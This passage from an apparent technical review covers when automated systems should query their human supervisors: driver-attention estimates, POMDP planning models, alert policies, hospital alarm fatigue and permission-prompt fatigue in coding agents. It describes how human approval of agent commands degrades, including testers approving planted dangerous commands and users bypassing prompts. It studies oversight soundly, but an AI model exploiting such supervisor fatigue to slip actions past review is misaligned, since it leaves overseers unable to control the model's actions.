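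Silence is a mild sign of inattention, yet the estimated probability that the driver is inattentive is lower than before the car asked. The entire drop comes from the assumption that questions work. If the question had no effect on attention, the same silence would raise the probability from 50% to 60%. If a designer sets the questions' assumed success rate (60% here) too high, the car's estimate of the driver's attention will rise each time it asks, even if the driver never looks up. Continued silence does eventually correct the estimate. If each further silent step is equally informative and nothing else changes, the probability of inattention passes 50% again at the fourth silent step.

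A query can rouse an inattentive driver, which changes the attention it is meant to measure. After the quick correct answer, the chance that the driver is inattentive is only 5%. But the chance that they were inattentive just before the question has fallen only from 50% to 41%, because drivers whom the question has just roused answer as well as those who were already watching. The car can treat the answer as good evidence that the driver is attentive now, but it should not record that they were attentive before the question.

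The probabilities in such a model have to come from data. Drougard and colleagues planned to collect this data from volunteers playing an online version of the robot mission. When the situation called for an alarm, the game would show it only half the time, at random. Randomness matters because, as Feng points out, prompts can look more useful than they are if the system mostly issues them in easy situations or to responsive people. The Berkeley experiment can't supply the success rate, because it did not measure how many people a query made attentive.

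### When watching is enough

Passive sensing can sometimes make the question unnecessary. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a camera records the driver checking a side road, then a mirror, then a pedestrian at the kerb. If 95% of attentive drivers would look around like this and only 5% of inattentive ones would, the estimated probability that the driver is inattentive falls from 50% to 5%. A quick correct answer would lower it just as far, but the car would have to interrupt the driver to get one. Asking anyway would lower the probability only to 2% before the driver answers.

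If 30% of inattentive drivers face forward, seeing a driver face forward lowers the estimated probability that they are inattentive only from 50% to 24%. Watching for longer may not help much, because a daydreaming driver can stare ahead for minutes. If the software treats each camera reading as independent evidence, three such readings will lower the estimate from 50% to 3%, even though the driver may have noticed nothing.

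A query is most useful as a measurement when the driver is looking straight ahead but has given no sign of following the traffic. It may also rouse a driver who is absorbed in a phone, but the answer adds little to what the car can already detect.

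## Deciding when to ask with a planning model

A system that can estimate its supervisor's attention still needs a rule for when to ask. A good rule weighs the chance that the person is inattentive, the chance of a handoff before the question's effect wears off, and the burden of interrupting them. The most complete planning model for attention queries comes from the Berkeley group. In simulation, it raised the share of real requests answered correctly from 92.8% to 98.2% with less than one attention query per request, though the simulated driver came from the same model that produced the plan.

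### Rules a planner has to beat

The simplest rule is to ask at a fixed interval, such as every five minutes. It needs no sensors and is easy to explain, but the driver can learn the rhythm, and the car will ask as often on an empty motorway as near roadworks. Random timing removes the rhythm but still doesn't adjust to the driver or the road.

Under a threshold rule, the car asks whenever it estimates that the probability of inattention is above a set level, such as 55%. This spares a driver who is clearly watching, but the rule ignores whether a handoff is likely, so someone who reads a book for an hour on an easy road will get one question after another.

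Another approach is to set a price on each question. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010) did this in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* for agents that are unsure what their operator wants. For each question it could ask, the agent goes through the possible answers and works out how much better it would act if it knew each one:

expected gain = sum over answers of (chance of the answer) × (value of the best plan given the answer − value of the current plan given the answer)

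The agent then picks the question with the largest gain and asks it only if the gain outweighs the time and attention the question would take from the operator.

*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) compares the expected-gain method with one that asks about whatever the agent is most unsure of. The simulated agent moved around a grid of 441 squares without knowing where the rewards and penalties lay. The expected-gain method always chose the better first question because it took account of which squares mattered to the agent's plans. It did not always choose the better series of questions, since it considers only one at a time. Cohn and colleagues regard planning the whole series as computationally intractable. By the same reasoning, a car should question its driver only when the question would improve something the car or the driver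 will do, not just because the car is uncertain about the driver.

These agents needed the answers, though, and their questions took up the operator's attention without changing how attentive the operator was later. A planner for attention queries has to model how the operator's attention drifts and how it responds to questions.

### What a POMDP is

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model for choosing actions when the true state of things is hidden. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give the standard account in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, using a robot that must find its way through an office building where many corridors look alike. The model has these parts:

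- **States:** the situations that may hold, such as the driver being attentive or inattentive.
- **Actions:** what the system can do, such as ask or stay silent.
- **Transition probabilities:** how likely each state is to follow from the present state and action.
- **Observations:** what the system can detect, and how likely each observation is in each state.
- **Rewards:** a number for how good or bad each outcome is.
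- **Discount factor:** a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Because the system can't see the state, it has to act on its belief. A policy gives an action for each belief, and the best policy earns the most discounted reward on average.

A POMDP does not distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action does both. A robot that stops to ask the way loses time but learns where it is, and one that hits a wall learns that it was in a dead end. This makes POMDPs well suited to attention queries.

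### The Berkeley model, step by step

Pant and colleagues define a state by the driver's attention level and a timer that shows whether a question is on the screen. They divide the 4 seconds allowed for an answer into three steps of about 1.33 seconds. The timer is at 0 when there is no question, and it counts 1, 2, 3 during an attention query and −1, −2, −3 during a real request. With two attention levels and seven timer settings, there are 14 states.

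The three actions are no question, an attention query and a real request. The planner chooses only between the first two, because real requests depend on what the car's perception software fails to recognise. If a real request arises during an attention query, it replaces the query and the timer jumps to −1.

The model also has three possible observations: no response, a correct answer and a wrong answer. When the car asks an inattentive driver an attention query, the timer moves to 1 and the driver may become attentive at that moment. If they don't answer, the timer moves to 2 and then 3. It resets to 0 when they answer or when the third step ends. The model allows for gaze or posture readings as further observations, but the web game collected none.

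Pant and colleagues estimated the probabilities from recordings of the game with the Baum-Welch algorithm. It starts with a guess at the probabilities and uses each player's responses to estimate how likely they were to be attentive at each moment. It then recalculates the probabilities from these estimates, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. In this model, the next state depends on the latest response, because an answer resets the timer. The standard algorithm doesn't allow for this, so the researchers added the previous response to the definition of a state.

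The algorithm can reach different results from different starting guesses. The Berkeley guess already had attentive people answering faster and more accurately, and questions tending to make people attentive. The fitted model is consistent with both assumptions, but this is weaker support for them than if the algorithm had started from a neutral guess. The recordings also contain no information about players between questions, so the algorithm could only use responses at least 10 seconds apart to estimate how attention drifts.

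Pant and colleagues checked the fit by comparing the fitted model with ten models that had the same structure but random probabilities. The recorded responses were 11 times as likely under the fitted model as under the average random one, and 4.6 times as likely as under the best random one. Models with random probabilities are easy to outperform, so a more useful comparison would be with a fitted model in which questions have no effect on attention.

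The last ingredient is p, the probability that a real request arises in any time step. The planner can't control real requests, so it averages over them:

chance of next state = p × (chance if a real request arises) + (1 − p) × (chance if none arises)

Pant and colleagues keep p constant and describe this as a simplification. With a constant p, the planner can't save its questions for places where the car is likely to need help.

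### What the reward encourages

The planner's behaviour depends on what the designers reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car asks an attention query | −0.01 |
| The driver answers an attention query correctly | +0.01 |
| The driver answers a real request correctly | +0.95, +0.90 or +0.86 in the first, second or third step |
| The driver answers a real request wrongly | −2 (apparently intended) |
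| Anything else | 0 |

The first term discourages constant questioning, and the second favours questions that the driver answers correctly. The third rewards early correct answers slightly more than late ones. The fourth penalises a wrong answer much more than a slow one.

The penalty for wrong answers appears to have a sign error in both versions of the paper. The formula gives the reward as −C₄ and requires C₄ to be zero or more, but the listed value of C₄ is −2. With that value, a wrong answer would earn +2, more than a correct one. The mistake is probably only in the text. The learned policy earned 37% more reward than a car that never asked, although its drivers gave only 6% more correct answers. If wrong answers had earned a bonus, the difference in reward would have been smaller than 6%.

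Two other features of the reward matter more for anyone copying it. When a driver ignores a real request, the planner misses the reward but receives no penalty, so the reward function ranks silence above a wrong answer. In a car that is waiting to learn whether to stop, silence could be just as dangerous as a wrong answer.

The other problem is that a correct answer cancels the penalty for asking. Even distracted players answered 89% of questions correctly, so the average penalty per query is only about 0.001. If a driver looks up from a book, answers correctly and goes back to reading, the model treats this as no interruption at all. A designer who wants the model to account for interruptions should penalize every query, whether or not the answer is correct.

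### One decision worked by hand

A simplified version of the calculation shows what the planner has to weigh. All the numbers here are illustrative, though most come from the Berkeley study. The car should ask if

b × q × p × Δ × L > c

- b is the belief that the driver is inattentive.
- q = 0.6 is the chance that a question makes an inattentive driver attentive.
- p is the chance of a real request while the driver is still attentive as a result.
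- Δ = 0.072 is the gap in accuracy between undistracted and distracted players.
- L = 3 is the loss from a wrong answer, since a correct one earns about 1 and a wrong one costs 2.
- c = 0.01 is the cost of asking, with no refund for a correct answer.

Suppose the car thinks the driver is as likely to be inattentive as not, and p is 0.3. The expected benefit of asking is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.072 × 3 ≈ 0.019, almost twice the cost, so the car should ask. Dividing the cost by everything except b gives the belief at which asking just breaks even:

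0.01 / (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.072 × 3) ≈ 0.26

If p is 0.05 and the effect lasts a single time step, the car should never ask, because the expected benefit is about 0.006 even if the driver is certainly inattentive. But if the driver stays attentive for five steps, or nearly 7 seconds, the car can expect 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 real requests in that time. The threshold is then 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.25 × 0.072 × 3) ≈ 0.31.

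A small change in how long the effect lasts can therefore change the policy from never asking to asking whenever the driver is at least moderately likely to be inattentive.

By the same formula, asking is much harder to justify in a reliable car. In the earlier example of a car that needs its driver once in 100 hours, p is about 1 in 6,000. Asking a driver who is certainly inattentive is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at least as bad as about 139,000 interruptions. That valuation could be reasonable if a wrong answer might cause a fatal crash, but not if the car could simply stop. If the car predicts a 30% chance that it will need help at the next junction, however, the threshold is 0.26 again.

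The formula evaluates one question in isolation, whereas a full planner also compares asking now with asking later. It can do this with value iteration, described by Kaelbling and colleagues, which calculates how good each state is with one step left, uses those values to calculate how good each state is with two steps left, and continues until the values barely change. The resulting plan can save a question until just before a likely handoff, when asking it is more useful.

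With the Berkeley discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward two minutes away is worth about 40% as much as an immediate one, and a reward an hour away is worth practically nothing. The planner therefore does not account for habits that its questions create over weeks.

### How the policy did in simulation

Pant and colleagues compared four rules on the simulated driver. They ran each rule 100 times, with each run lasting 100 steps, or a little over two minutes.

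| Rule | Correct answers to real requests | Average steps to respond | Attention queries per real request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 98.2% | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| No attention queries | 92.8% | 1.57 | 0 |
| Random | 95.4% | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Belief threshold | 95.9% | 1.54 | 2.90 |

The learned policy produced the most correct answers, with fewer queries than the other two rules that used any. If real drivers behaved like the simulated one, the policy would eliminate three-quarters of the errors while adding less than one question per real request.

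The main reason for doubt is that the planner was tested on a driver simulated with the same fitted model it used to plan. If that model overestimates how well questions work, the simulated driver will also respond too well, so the test can't reveal the mistake.

The simulated results also differ from those from real people. In the web experiment, a query shortly before a real request made distracted players 154 ms faster but had no measurable effect on accuracy. In the simulation, accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points, while response time fell by only 0.01 steps, or about 13 ms. Even the threshold rule, at 2.9 queries per request, reduced response time by only about 40 ms. The fitted model seems to have turned the effect on speed into an effect on accuracy.

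The size of the gain is also suspicious. The simulated driver was 98.2% accurate, higher than the 96.6% for real players who had no arithmetic to distract them. That could happen, because the undistracted players' attention may also have wandered. But if attentive and inattentive drivers differed only as much as the game's answers with and without arithmetic, questions could not have raised accuracy above 96.6%.

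The comparison with the threshold rule is also less informative than it looks. In the text of both versions, the car asks when the belief in "inattentive" exceeds the belief in "attentive" by 0.1, a threshold of 55%. The formula in the conference version has 0.5 instead of 0.1, which would make the threshold 75%. Neither version reports trying other thresholds. The hand calculation also produces a threshold, so a well-chosen one might do nearly as well as the learned policy and would be much easier to explain to a safety assessor.

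It is also odd that the threshold rule asked more than three times as many questions as the learned policy but got fewer correct answers. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out fatigue from too many questions, so it is unclear why the extra questions didn't help. They say the learned policy asks less because of the penalty for asking, but the refund for correct answers brings that penalty close to zero. A designer who wants to use the model should examine the fitted probabilities to find out why the learned policy waits.

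Pant and colleagues also tested the planner with the wrong value of p. They trained a policy for p = 0.3 and ran it with true values from 0.1 to 0.5. Its reward was within about 5% of what a policy trained for the correct value would have earned. This is reassuring within that range, but even at p = 0.1 a real request arises about every 13 seconds. In the web game, one came every 30 seconds, which corresponds to a p of about 0.04, below the tested range. The test doesn't show how the policy would behave in a car that needs help once a day.

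### Planning as if attention were visible

Exact solutions to POMDPs are hard to compute, so designers often use shortcuts. Pant and colleagues used value iteration to work out the best action for each state and then used the car's belief to choose between actions. This closely resembles a shortcut called QMDP, which scores each action by its value in every possible state, weighted by the belief in that state:

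score of an action = sum over states of (belief in the state) × (value of the action in that state)

QMDP is flawed because those values are correct only if the system will see the true state from the next step onward. An appendix to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) explains that QMDP therefore ignores the value of gathering information and reduces uncertainty only incidentally. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes the same criticism of planners that treat uncertainty as if it will "magically disappear" after their next action.

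In an invented example, a car will reach a difficult junction in the next time step, and its driver is equally likely to be attentive or inattentive. The car can slow down, for a penalty of 1, or rely on the driver, for a penalty of 0 if they are attentive and 3 if they aren't. Before deciding, it can ask a question, for a penalty of 0.1, that reveals the driver's state without changing it.

| Choice now | True expected cost | Cost according to QMDP |
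|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Don't ask | 1.0, because the car has to slow down to be safe | 0.5 |

QMDP assumes that the driver's state will be observable at the junction whether or not the car asks, so asking adds a penalty of 0.1 and no benefit. The car therefore doesn't ask, gets no information about the driver's state and has to slow down every time.

The shortcut does account for a question making the driver more alert, since that changes the state itself. This is most of the benefit of asking in the Berkeley model, where the car can use what it learns only to decide whether to ask again, so the shortcut probably did little harm there. It would do more harm in a planner that could also use the information to slow down or request a handoff early.

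Feng argues that a car should plan its questions and its driving together. The plan should specify how long the car can wait for an answer and what it will do if the answer is ambiguous or never comes. The car also has to remain safe while the question is open. The Berkeley planner covers none of this, because it leaves out the car's movements.

### A learned alert policy tested on people

More recent planners mostly schedule alerts or requests for help rather than attention queries. One of them has been tested in a way that the Berkeley policy has not. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. The participants also had to check the robot's labels of detected objects, which kept them busy. When the robot got stuck, they could guide it by placing a waypoint on a map.

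Each person completed three 10-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot gave no alerts. In another, it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert if it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In the third, it used a policy, learned from 134 simulated missions, for sending alerts when the robot was unlikely to recover alone and a person was likely to be able to help.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
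|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy led to 14% more exploration than the fixed rules, with 37% fewer alerts and a lower workload. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Participants said alerts were most useful when they were busy with the other task, because the alerts reminded them to return to the robot. A request for help can therefore partly serve as an attention query.

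Participants reported a higher workload without alerts than with either kind of alert, because they had to keep checking the robot themselves.

The experiment doesn't show that planning ahead made the difference, because the learned policy also had better information than the fixed rules. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that used the same two predictions as the learned policy. The robot asked for help if its own expected progress was below 0.2 and the expected benefit of help was above 0.2. With simulated expert operators, the fixed rules explored 199 m², this simple rule 219 m² and the learned policy 232 m². Better predictions alone thus accounted for about 60% of the improvement. The test with real people didn't include the simple rule.

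The reward also differs from the Berkeley one in that it doesn't penalize useful alerts, however busy the supervisor is. An alert that leads to successful help earns between 6 and 11 points, while one that leads to unsuccessful help loses 1. If nobody responds, the robot loses 1 point if it makes progress anyway and gains 1 if it remains stuck. The model doesn't track the supervisor's attention either, and its simulated operators always responded at once. Jiang and colleagues list these immediate responses as a limitation, along with the small number of participants, most of whom were novices.

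### Planners that account for time and gaze

A spoken question takes time to say, and most planners don't account for this. In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) built a planner that chooses when to speak, what about, and how long the message should be. It assumes about 0.3 seconds per word and adds delays for understanding and reacting. A driver who hears "Slow down!" can start to respond after about half a second but may brake too hard. A sentence that also explains where another car is coming from leads to a better response but may finish too late.

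The planner also incurs a penalty for every message. In simulated flying, driving and cooking tasks, it succeeded over 40% more often than methods that ignored the delays. All the people in these tests were synthetic, and a language model estimated how quickly they would understand each message. Hsu and colleagues leave calibration against real people to future work.

Timing also matters for attention queries. At 0.3 seconds per word, the question "What is the vehicle on the road to the right doing?" takes 3.3 seconds to ask. That would use up most of the 4 seconds allowed for an answer in the Berkeley model. So a planner for spoken questions needs separate time steps for asking and answering, and it must start early enough to finish before a likely handoff.

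*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes a planner that highlights problems on a drone supervisor's screen. The planner learned using a simulation of where the supervisor would look, with a fixed penalty for each highlight. In one example, high wind and a rotor fault affected the same drone. Once the supervisor knew about both, the planner removed its highlights, even though the wind was still dangerous. A rule that highlighted every problem for five seconds might have drawn attention to the wind again unnecessarily.

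This principle is useful for attention queries, since a car shouldn't ask about a van the driver has just been watching. But the policy's behaviour depended heavily on the penalty and the simulated gaze. If real supervisors look at something without taking it in, the policy may remove a highlight they still need.

Attention can also affect when control should switch between the person and the machine. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models the person's propensity to override the machine, which is higher when they are attentive. A takeover becomes likely once the advantage of human control exceeds a set cost divided by this propensity. If the propensity falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the advantage has to be four times as large before the person is likely to step in. A planner could use this relationship to estimate the value of an attention query at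 Level 2, where a driver may have to intervene without a request from the car.

### One person supervising many agents

The Berkeley model assumes one system and one supervisor, but a person may oversee several software agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation. Each agent has some work it can do alone and one missing requirement, which it can find by searching existing records or by asking the human, who is only sometimes available. After submitting a question, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if a search finds the answer first. A central controller decides which questions to submit and which one the human answers next.

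Unlike a car approaching a junction, these agents can wait, and they ask only questions they need answered. But the central controller would be just as important for attention queries. Five agents that each check on their supervisor every ten minutes would together interrupt that person every two minutes, and none of them could tell from its own records that this was too often. A shared planner could treat an answer to one agent as evidence that the person is at their desk, but not that they have been following the other four agents' work.

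*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) sets a budget for interruptions in each task rather than only penalizing each question. It compares agents that have asked the same number of questions or imposed the same total burden. The Berkeley comparison would be more convincing if the random and threshold rules had also been limited to 0.83 queries per real request, because the results would then show how much of the learned policy's advantage came from choosing better moments to ask.

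## Setting a price on asking too often

A penalty or a budget for questions helps only if it is roughly the right size, and there are no good measurements of how much an attention query burdens the person who answers it. The closest evidence comes from hospitals and software agents, where people tend to respond less reliably as they get more prompts. If attention queries work the same way, the tenth question in an hour is a greater burden than the first, and a planner has to keep track of how much it has already asked. In an illustrative model that tracks this, a question every 6 minutes keeps a supervisor more responsive than one every 2 minutes or every 20.

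### Five costs and how to measure them

Over-querying can do harm in at least five ways.

| Cost | What happens | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The person loses time and their place in another task | Time from the prompt to the first useful action on the old task; extra errors in the next minute |
| Mental fatigue | Answering uses up effort | Loss of speed and accuracy over a session, and how much of it a rest restores |
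| Habituation | The person answers without thinking | Share of planted errors or oddities that they catch |
| Distrust | The person expects the next prompt not to matter | Response to real requests after many needless prompts and after few |
| Annoyance | The person mutes the prompts or switches them off | Share of people who do so, and how soon |

Any of the first four can cause slow or careless answers, so a designer has to change one thing at a time to tell them apart. A rest should relieve fatigue but do little for distrust. A new sound or layout should reduce habituation, at least for a while. If neither works, the designer can cut the needless prompts and see whether people begin to take the remaining ones seriously.

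### Lost time and lost work

A question takes up more time than the answer does, because the person also has to find their place again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone spends 5 seconds hearing and answering a question and another 10 getting back into a report. Ten questions an hour then take 2.5 minutes and thirty take 7.5, but a log of answer times would include only a third of that.

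For a Level 2 driver, the interrupted task is watching the road. A driver who looks right to answer a question about a van isn't looking at a cyclist on the left. Researchers should therefore count the hazards that people miss in the few seconds after a question, and compare that count with the number missed in similar periods without a question.

The burden of a query also depends on its timing. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A Level 3 car whose driver is watching a film could wait until the end of a scene to send a query, if no handoff is likely before then.

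Software agents give a rough idea of how much prompts can delay work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before running a command. In "auto mode", an automated check reviews the commands instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers who use this mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes. But these customers chose the mode and may differ from those who didn't. The agent can also keep working while nobody is at the desk, so the increase reflects more than the time people save by not answering prompts and recovering from the interruptions.

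### Clinical reminders

The most detailed figures on how prompts compete come from medicine. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of electronic records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The software issued almost 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 a year and accepted about 19% of them.

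Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, so three more reminders would correspond to about a third of the original rate (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The number of visits a clinician handled made no measurable difference.

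These results compare different clinicians, so they can't show what would happen if one clinician received fewer reminders. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had sicker patients, although the analysis adjusted for the number of illnesses. Many refusals were also probably correct, since a repeated reminder often gives a doctor no new information. An attention query avoids this ambiguity because it has a right answer, so a wrong or missing answer is a failure whatever the reason.

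Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders. If people tune out what they have seen before, acceptance should peak early and then fall. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed this pattern, and patients are more likely to have had that vaccine elsewhere as the season goes on. This is weak evidence against habituation, because six reminders are few and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of others. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

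The most useful finding for a designer is that when clinicians had rejected a reminder, they rejected 88% of its later repeats, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. A supervisor who has ignored a question about a junction will probably ignore it again, so the system should ask something else or wait.

The evidence on mental fatigue itself is thinner. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and busier shifts may have caused both the additional alerts and the tiredness.

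### Hospital alarms

Hospital monitors show how people respond when almost no prompt requires action. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. Most of the 2.56 million alarms were silent messages on a screen. The audible ones sounded 187 times per bed per day, or about once every eight minutes. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% false.

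In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues tested whether alarms that need no action slow nurses' responses to later alarms. In 2012 and 2013 they filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and timed their responses to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The table gives response times from their statistical model, grouped by how many alarms that needed no action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

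| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

Response times roughly tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. The differences between the middle and highest groups weren't statistically significant. On the ward, the highest group had the lowest observed median response time, 8.3 minutes, and the slowdown came from a minority of very long delays.

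Bonafide and colleagues couldn't adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse may respond slowly because another patient needs them, or because they have learned that this child's monitor goes off whenever the child moves. The study is therefore consistent with alarm fatigue but doesn't establish it. Laboratory experiments support the idea more firmly. Bonafide and colleagues cite two from 1995 as evidence that people quickly learn to ignore alarms, or respond more slowly, when most are false. Ancker and colleagues describe one likely mechanism, called probability matching, in which people respond about as often as responding has proved useful.

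Removing needless prompts is the obvious remedy, but it can raise the acceptance rate without making people more attentive. Ancker and colleagues report that after one hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, pharmacists overrode 86% of alerts instead of 93%, so acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%. If half the original alerts were irrelevant and nobody ever accepted them, the other half would have had a 14% acceptance rate all along, and the pharmacists wouldn't have changed their behaviour. To find out whether people have become more attentive, a designer has to compare their response to the same kind of prompt before and after the cut.

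A short delay can remove many prompts. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. Similarly, a car that waited for several seconds of inattention would prompt its driver far less often than one that reacted to every brief glance away.

### How a query differs from a false alarm

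A false alarm reports a danger that isn't there, which gives people good reason to doubt the system. An attention query is a question rather than a report, and the person can find the correct answer by looking. If the car then replies "Correct. That was a check", the driver can tell that it had already recognised the object. A driver who ignores the question also gives the car some evidence of inattention, whereas a nurse who ignores a false alarm provides no such evidence.

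Better sensors reduce false alarms but not queries, because the designer chooses how many queries to send. This makes over-querying easier to fix than alarm fatigue, and designers can't blame it on technology that isn't good enough yet.

The difference shrinks when a query looks like a real request and the car never indicates which it was. How much it shrinks depends on the share of prompts that are real, which was 55% under the learned policy in the Berkeley simulation. A car that needs its driver once in 100 hours and sends ten queries an hour would send 1,000 queries for each real request. A driver who responded only in proportion to how often the car needed help would ignore almost every prompt.

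Designers should report how many prompts a supervisor gets per hour and what share of them were real requests rather than checks that look the same. They should also measure responses to real requests separately, since a supervisor who answers checks well may not take a real request seriously.

### Approving what software agents do

People who supervise software agents now answer some of the most frequent prompts in any job. A permission prompt is both a handoff request, because the agent can't continue without an answer, and a computer security warning. But most of the commands that agents ask to run are harmless, so the supervisor gets a long run of prompts that need no thought.

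Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, while its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because nearly all of the commands may deserve approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as evidence that people trust the agent more, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving.

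A planted error is a better test. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

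The fall from 17% to 5% is the most direct evidence here that prompts wear people down within a single session. If each prompt cut the detection rate by the same proportion, the cut would be about 2.4% per prompt, since 0.976⁵⁰ ≈ 0.3. But there are reasons for caution. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. The testers had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its automated check.

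People catch more threats when they are looking for them. Players of an online game about approving agent commands missed one threat in three over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The source is a blog post, the players were self-selected, and some of the game's prompts were ambiguous. But the gap between catching two-thirds of threats and catching 14% suggests that habit and expectation account for many of the misses in ordinary work.

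The content of a prompt also matters. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a raw, single-line command, while some agents ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may reject a plan only because they want something different, so the contrast overstates the gain in safety. But it does suggest that people still think about prompts that are rarer and easier to judge.

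Oversight has burdens besides prompts. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied what happens when people watch an agent work. They gave 22 participants tasks on 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Participants did half of the tasks themselves. For the other half, they used a "watch mode" that played a recording of an agent doing the task. They could pause or skip the recording if they disagreed with what the agent did.

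Participants did better watching an agent than working alone on 10 of the 16 designs, equally well on four and worse on two. The paper's figure of 14 improvements includes the ties. For the ticked box, the share of people who avoided the trap rose from 33% to 80%. Much of the gain came from stopping whenever the agent did something unexpected. But participants paid attention mainly to what the agent had selected, and they reported noticing slightly fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missing something.

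When nothing surprised them, participants mostly accepted what the agent did, but they almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order. This is encouraging for occasional, well-timed questions. It is little evidence of how people would respond to the fiftieth question, because each person watched only eight short recordings and the study counted continued playback as approval. Tang and colleagues warn that constant confirmations would be a heavy burden.

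### When people switch the prompts off

Annoyance becomes a safety problem when people turn off the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with software agents. Human review contributed to 105 of them, and users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those. According to the paper, users accept this risk because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session.

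Hospital staff do the same. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found that alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined them. In some, nurses avoided or disabled alarms because they had found the fatigue unsustainable.

Switching the queries off also distorts the evidence. Suppose 100 drivers try attention queries and the 40 most irritated turn them off within a month. The log will then cover only the other 60, who answer quickly and willingly, and the designer may conclude that people have got used to the questions. The designer should count everyone who started and treat those who switched off as getting no benefit.

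### Why a constant penalty can't represent fatigue

The Berkeley model gives every query the same penalty. Thirty queries in one hour followed by 29 silent hours therefore receive the same total penalty as one query an hour for 30 hours, even though the two schedules are very different for the driver.

A constant penalty also affects only the planner's score and leaves the simulated driver unchanged. Each question works as well as the first, however many the driver has already answered. Pant and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it makes the right penalty hard to choose. They add that asking as often as possible will get the fastest responses in simulation.

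Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because it can also prevent useful questions. In the earlier hand calculation, the expected benefit of a question just before a likely handoff was almost twice its penalty. Doubling the penalty to prevent long runs of questions would also prevent this one, which might have been the only useful question of the trip. Calinescu and colleagues treat nuisance as one of three separate objectives, which helps a designer see the trade-off, but a simple count of alerts still wouldn't measure how tired the driver is.

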